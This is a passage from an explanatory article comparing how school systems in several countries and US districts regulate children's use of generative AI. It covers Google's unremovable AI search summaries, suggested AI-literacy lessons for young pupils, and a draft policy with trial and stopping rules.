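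Denmark has issued recommendations, which a school leader can depart from for a good reason. This flexibility suits a subject that changes every few months, but it leaves parents with little to appeal to if a school leader ignores the recommendations. Danish privacy law is much firmer. In 2022 the country's data protection authority stopped the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's Chromebooks and school software because it hadn't properly assessed the risks to pupils. In 2024 the authority ordered 53 municipalities to stop passing pupils' data to Google for purposes the law didn't allow. The checks on Danish schools' compliance therefore come mostly from the data protection authority, which enforces rules written before chatbots existed.

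China's Ministry of Education set national rules for generative AI in schools in May 2025. Primary pupils may not independently use tools that generate open-ended content, although teachers can use them in class. Older pupils get more freedom, and those aged about 12 to 15 examine how the software produces its answers. The ministry wants to stop pupils from depending on AI for their thinking. It also tells schools to use only tools from approved lists.

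How the Chinese rule applies depends on the word "independently". The rule clearly allows a teacher to type in the class's ideas for a dragon. It is less clear whether it allows the Chinese art pupils' group work with AskArt, because they made the requests themselves but with teachers present.

China combines this restriction with lessons. Since autumn 2025, schools in the city of Beijing have had to teach pupils about AI for at least eight hours a year, starting in primary school.

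### Systems that start early

In autumn 2025, the United Arab Emirates made AI a subject in all its government schools, starting in kindergarten, to prepare children for a technology it expects to transform work. The youngest children, who start at four, learn through stories and play, which don't require a chatbot. Slightly older children compare machines with people. The ministry writes the curriculum and fits it into existing computing lessons, so it can check what teachers cover much as it does for any other subject.

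South Korea went further. In March 2025 it introduced digital textbooks with AI features for several year groups, including pupils of about 8 to 10. The books were meant to adapt maths and English exercises to each child, and most of what they did wasn't open-ended generation. Teachers and parents complained about technical faults, extra work and screen time, and in August the National Assembly reduced the books from official textbooks to optional materials. Many schools then stopped using them. The government had screened the books' content beforehand but hadn't run a large trial to find out whether they helped.

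The US state of Utah offers Gemini to about 680,000 pupils of all school ages to support personalised teaching and prepare them for digital work, according to the Utah State Board of Education.

| School system | Can primary pupils operate generative AI themselves? | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | No, except for disability and language support | Approval of products; trust in staff |
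| Los Angeles | No, on district devices or accounts | Web filter |
| Seattle | Only approved tools | Blocks on unapproved tools |
| Norway | Almost never | Municipalities |
| Denmark | Schools decide, with national recommendations | School leaders; data regulator |
| China | Not independently, for open-ended content | Approved lists |
| United Arab Emirates | The youngest learn about AI through stories and play | National curriculum |
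| Utah | Yes, if the local agency adopts Gemini | Local agencies |

### AI that the school can't switch off

The most visible problem this autumn has been Google Search, which keeps its AI features even where a school turns off the Gemini chatbot (*Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains*, 2026). According to Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Los Angeles at first told pupils to ignore the AI summaries, which are hard to "unsee". This is especially unrealistic for an eight-year-old, who may not know which part of the page AI wrote.

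Parents raised the summaries at a meeting of the Los Angeles board's AI committee on Friday 13 November, and by Monday they had disappeared from district devices. ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026) reports that the district probably used a third-party tool and made no announcement. So a district whose pupils supposedly couldn't use generative AI had in fact let them read it for about ten weeks. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, called Google's insistence on keeping the two together an effort to "hold school districts hostage", according to Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*

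Google says children benefit from these features. It told PBS News that Common Sense Media had tested "ambiguous and contrived" searches that don't reflect how people use the product (*Google's AI Search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*). That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't explain why a school that disagrees with Google shouldn't be able to switch the features off.

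Fairfax County in Virginia has built its own browser plug-in to remove the summaries. A plug-in or filter works only until Google changes the page, so someone has to keep testing it. Los Angeles calls its own block temporary. LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026) says Google's new defaults for schools start in January, which leaves little time to find another search engine.

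Primary schools can avoid the open web more easily than secondary schools, because a class of seven-year-olds studying otters needs only a handful of good pages. Education Week (2026) recommends databases and other tools that school librarians have vetted. Choosing them takes time, however, and 11-year-olds will eventually need practice at searching the open web.

Search is the best-known case, but Klein also lists Canva (a design program), PowerPoint and translation tools among products that include generative AI. Companies can add such features quickly. Google (2026) opened Gemini in Classroom on the web from 10 August and on mobile from 17 August, with each account seeing the change within one to three days. Justin Reich of MIT told Jiang that schools now have to manage technology "whenever the tech industry decides we have to deal with it". Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, is off for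 school pupils until an administrator turns it on.

### Missing lists, untrained staff and homework

Eight days before the New York term began, officials hadn't said which 38 products they were changing, according to Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC’s new AI ban and screen time limits* (2026). Mamdani said the city had catalogued them and would send out the details. Until it did, a teacher of seven-year-olds could have planned September lessons around a program that was about to lose features. Officials had also admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI the schools were using, so they will struggle to measure how much the moratorium reduced it.

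It is also hard to say what counts as generative AI. New York's ban leaves out other kinds of AI, and a reading tutor may combine speech recognition with a small amount of generated feedback. *Seattle Schools AI Ban Covers K-5 After Safety Concerns* (Mills, 2026) reports that parents in Seattle asked for a public list of every app and device used at each grade, and for yearly consent before a product collects children's data. The list would probably help teachers as much as parents. Education Week (2026) reports that many districts don't say which AI tools are allowed, and that teachers and pupils then turn to general chatbots instead of products designed for classrooms.

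Jiang gives two examples of how training affects decisions about AI. Plymouth High School in Ohio kept Gemini off because its teachers hadn't learned to use it. Joyner's district in North Carolina trained principals, counsellors and teachers over the summer. Joyner also thinks access should depend on a pupil's abilities as well as age, and only trained staff could make that judgement.

School rules don't control what happens at home. In Los Angeles, the filter works on the family laptop when a pupil is signed in to her district account, but not when she signs out. When a reporter asked about cheating at home, New York's chancellor, Kamar Samuels, promised support for teachers and conversations with parents. A primary school can address the problem more directly by having children do the most important writing and arithmetic in class, and keeping homework to things like reading aloud to someone.

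### What the first term has shown

The early evidence from autumn 2026 is about enforcement, not learning. The Los Angeles episode shows that a filter can miss the AI feature pupils see most often. In Seattle, a middle school science teacher told Education Week (2026) that, before the November block, Gemini had been popping up on pupils' laptops and letting them get answers to online tests. Those pupils were older than primary age, but the same laptops and accounts are common in primary schools.

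The restrictions have also shown how little evidence some districts have for the AI they still allow. At a Seattle board meeting on 4 November, administrators defended AI in class, and board member Evan Briggs said their presentation was "based on vibes". This account is from Cruickshank (2026) in *Issue 51*, a newsletter that campaigns for limits on classroom technology, so the administrators might describe the meeting differently.

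New York may not learn much about young children from its moratorium. Every public school stopped pupil-facing generative AI up to grade 8 at the same time, so no group of the city's six-year-olds is still using the software for comparison. The city also introduced screen limits at the same time, so if reading scores rise, nobody will be able to say which change caused it. The coalition also has to report before the spring state test results are likely to be out. New York's five AI pilots are all in high schools.

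Other districts may decide without waiting for results. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board were lining up to sign a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

### Teaching about AI at ages 6 and 10

New York will require two 45-minute lessons a year on AI, but only in high school. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, notes that the announcement describes no such lessons for younger pupils. Yet a council member quoted in the city's press release praised it for "age-appropriate AI literacy in K–8". If a supporter on the council misunderstood the announcement, parents may well have too.

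Young children can learn a good deal about AI without using it. In a half-hour lesson for six-year-olds, a teacher could put out a teddy bear, a photograph of a hamster, a calculator and a smart speaker, and ask which can talk, which are alive and which could care about you. The children learn that something can talk without being alive. Next, they take the part of the computer. The teacher shows them six pictures of cats, all ginger, and tells them to work out a rule for "cat". When she holds up a black cat, anyone who settled on "orange and furry" has to say it isn't a cat. This shows them that a machine learns from the examples people choose. At the end, she tells them to fetch a grown-up if a machine at home says something strange or asks for a secret.

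Tone matters at this age, because a few sentences of description can change how a six-year-old feels about a robot. Cruickshank reports that Seattle families objected to a video about a robot dog, reportedly watched by elementary pupils, because they saw it as an attempt to make children embrace AI. One mother's sign at the rally read "A.I. is not your friend", which is closer to what the lesson should teach.

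Ten-year-olds can build a tiny language model on paper. Suppose the class collects 20 sentences from library books that contain "the dog" and tallies the next word: 9 have "barked", 6 have "ran" and 5 have "slept". They write each of the 20 words on a slip, put the slips in a bag and draw one to finish a new sentence. The chance of drawing "barked" is 45%. If they add ten sentences from a story about a lazy dog, all with "slept" as the next word, the chance of "slept" rises from 25% to 50% and the chance of "barked" falls to 30%. The method uses only word counts and no information about what a dog is. The teacher should explain that a real model takes account of far more than the previous two words, but pupils will have seen that text can sound right without anyone checking that it is true, and that changing the books changes the likely answer.

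Pupils can look for mistakes in one printed chatbot answer, or they can compare several answers to the same question and discuss why they differ, as Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media suggests. A teacher can run the request five times at her desk and print the answers. The class can also debate a case in roles: an illustrator, a Kenyan data labeller, a family living beside a data centre, a deaf pupil who relies on automatic captions, and a teacher with no free evenings. Each says whether the school should use AI and what would change their mind. Including people who benefit makes the lesson more honest, and more believable to pupils who already enjoy the software.

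The argument for making AI ethics lessons compulsory is based on fairness. If the lessons are optional, children get them only when a teacher is keen, and most British children in the Turing survey said no adult had ever explained AI to them. AI can also affect children who don't use it. Companies may have trained a model on their photographs or voices, and children can't object to this if they don't know about it.

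Opponents can reply that primary timetables are full, that few teachers know the subject, and that ethics lessons can turn into adults passing on their opinions. The last worry is serious, because campaigners on both sides have used unsound figures that a ten-year-old can't check. There is also little evidence so far that such lessons change what children do. These are good reasons to keep the requirement small and give teachers tested materials. Four lessons a year would probably be enough, and they could be taught within maths, English and science, since the dog exercise, for example, already gives practice with percentages.

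### Clauses for a careful policy

The terms for pupils should vary by age and by who operates the software. One reasonable version, before any exceptions, is this:

| Age | Teacher operates it before the class | Child uses a restricted tool | Child uses an open chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | Occasionally, with material the teacher has checked | Only in an approved trial | No |
| 8–9 | Yes | Only in an approved trial | No |
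| 10–11 | Yes | Yes, on topics the class has already studied | No; review this age group first |

The policy has age steps because a child needs to be able to doubt an answer before she works with it on her own, and she can do that sooner on a subject she knows. The rest of the policy could read as follows.

1. *The policy covers any software that generates text, images, audio or video, including features inside other products.* Without the last part, a school can ban chatbots and still have AI summaries on every search page.

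2. *The school publishes a list of approved products, with the purpose, the year groups and the person responsible for each. Staff use nothing else with pupils.* Teachers can follow a list more easily than a definition of generative AI. The person responsible also opens each product once a month on a pupil's account, because companies add features between reviews.

3. *When a child operates the software, an adult sits with a group of no more than eight and can see the screens. Homework never requires it.* Eight is a judgement, not a research finding, but one adult can't read 30 different answers. Homework happens where the school can't supervise.

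4. *The supplier doesn't train on pupils' work, voices or conversations, and deletes them by a stated date. Families who decline get an equally good activity with an adult.* Nobody can take a child's voice back out of a trained model. If refusing means that a child sits in the corridor, her parents haven't really had a choice.

5. *Staff may use approved tools to plan, but they mark work and make decisions about pupils themselves. They leave out names and personal details, and complete training before they use a tool with a class.* Labels and names can change the feedback a model gives, and an untrained teacher may not notice.

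6. *A named member of staff decides within ten school days on exceptions for disabled pupils and pupils learning the language.* New York has exceptions, but a child who needs one can lose half a term while adults work out whom to ask.

7. *Every class has lessons about AI each year, whether or not pupils use it.* Children will meet AI outside school under any policy.

8. *The school tries a new pupil-facing tool with some classes, chosen by lot, while others carry on as usual. All take the same test before and after, without the tool.* Children improve over a year anyway, so a rise in scores alone proves nothing.

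9. *The head teacher stops the trial under conditions that the governors have agreed in advance.* By the middle of a trial, staff have put work into the tool and the supplier is keen to continue, so it is much harder to agree on what would count as failure.

10. *Permission for each product ends on a fixed date, and so does each ban, unless the governors renew it.* Models, terms and evidence can all change within a year.

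If a single school ran the trial in clause 8 with two classes of 30, the difference in their average scores would have a margin of error of roughly 0.36 standard deviations either way, even after adjusting for scores on a fairly good starting test. That is larger than the gain in Sierra Leone, so the school could easily miss a real benefit of that size. Reducing the margin to about 0.1 would take nearly 400 children, or 13 classes, in each group, and more if the classes differ a lot from one another. Schools in a trust or district could manage that together. A single school can still learn whether children use the tool, whether they dislike it and whether it misinterprets some children's speech.

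The stopping conditions in clause 9 should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether they had been met. For a reading tutor, they might be:

- A child tells the software something worrying and no adult finds out that day.
- The supplier changes its data terms or adds a chatbot without telling the school.
- After six weeks, pupils average less than a third of the planned minutes.
- The software marks noticeably more false errors for children with one accent than for the rest.
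- The tutor replaces time that children used to spend reading to an adult.

The review should happen early enough to affect the next year's budget, such as by the end of April for a school year that starts in September. If governors haven't decided by the end of the summer term, the school switches the product off until they do. A lapsed ban could let a chatbot in by accident, so the approved list in clause 2 should still apply, and no new product should reach pupils until somebody has deliberately added it to the list.
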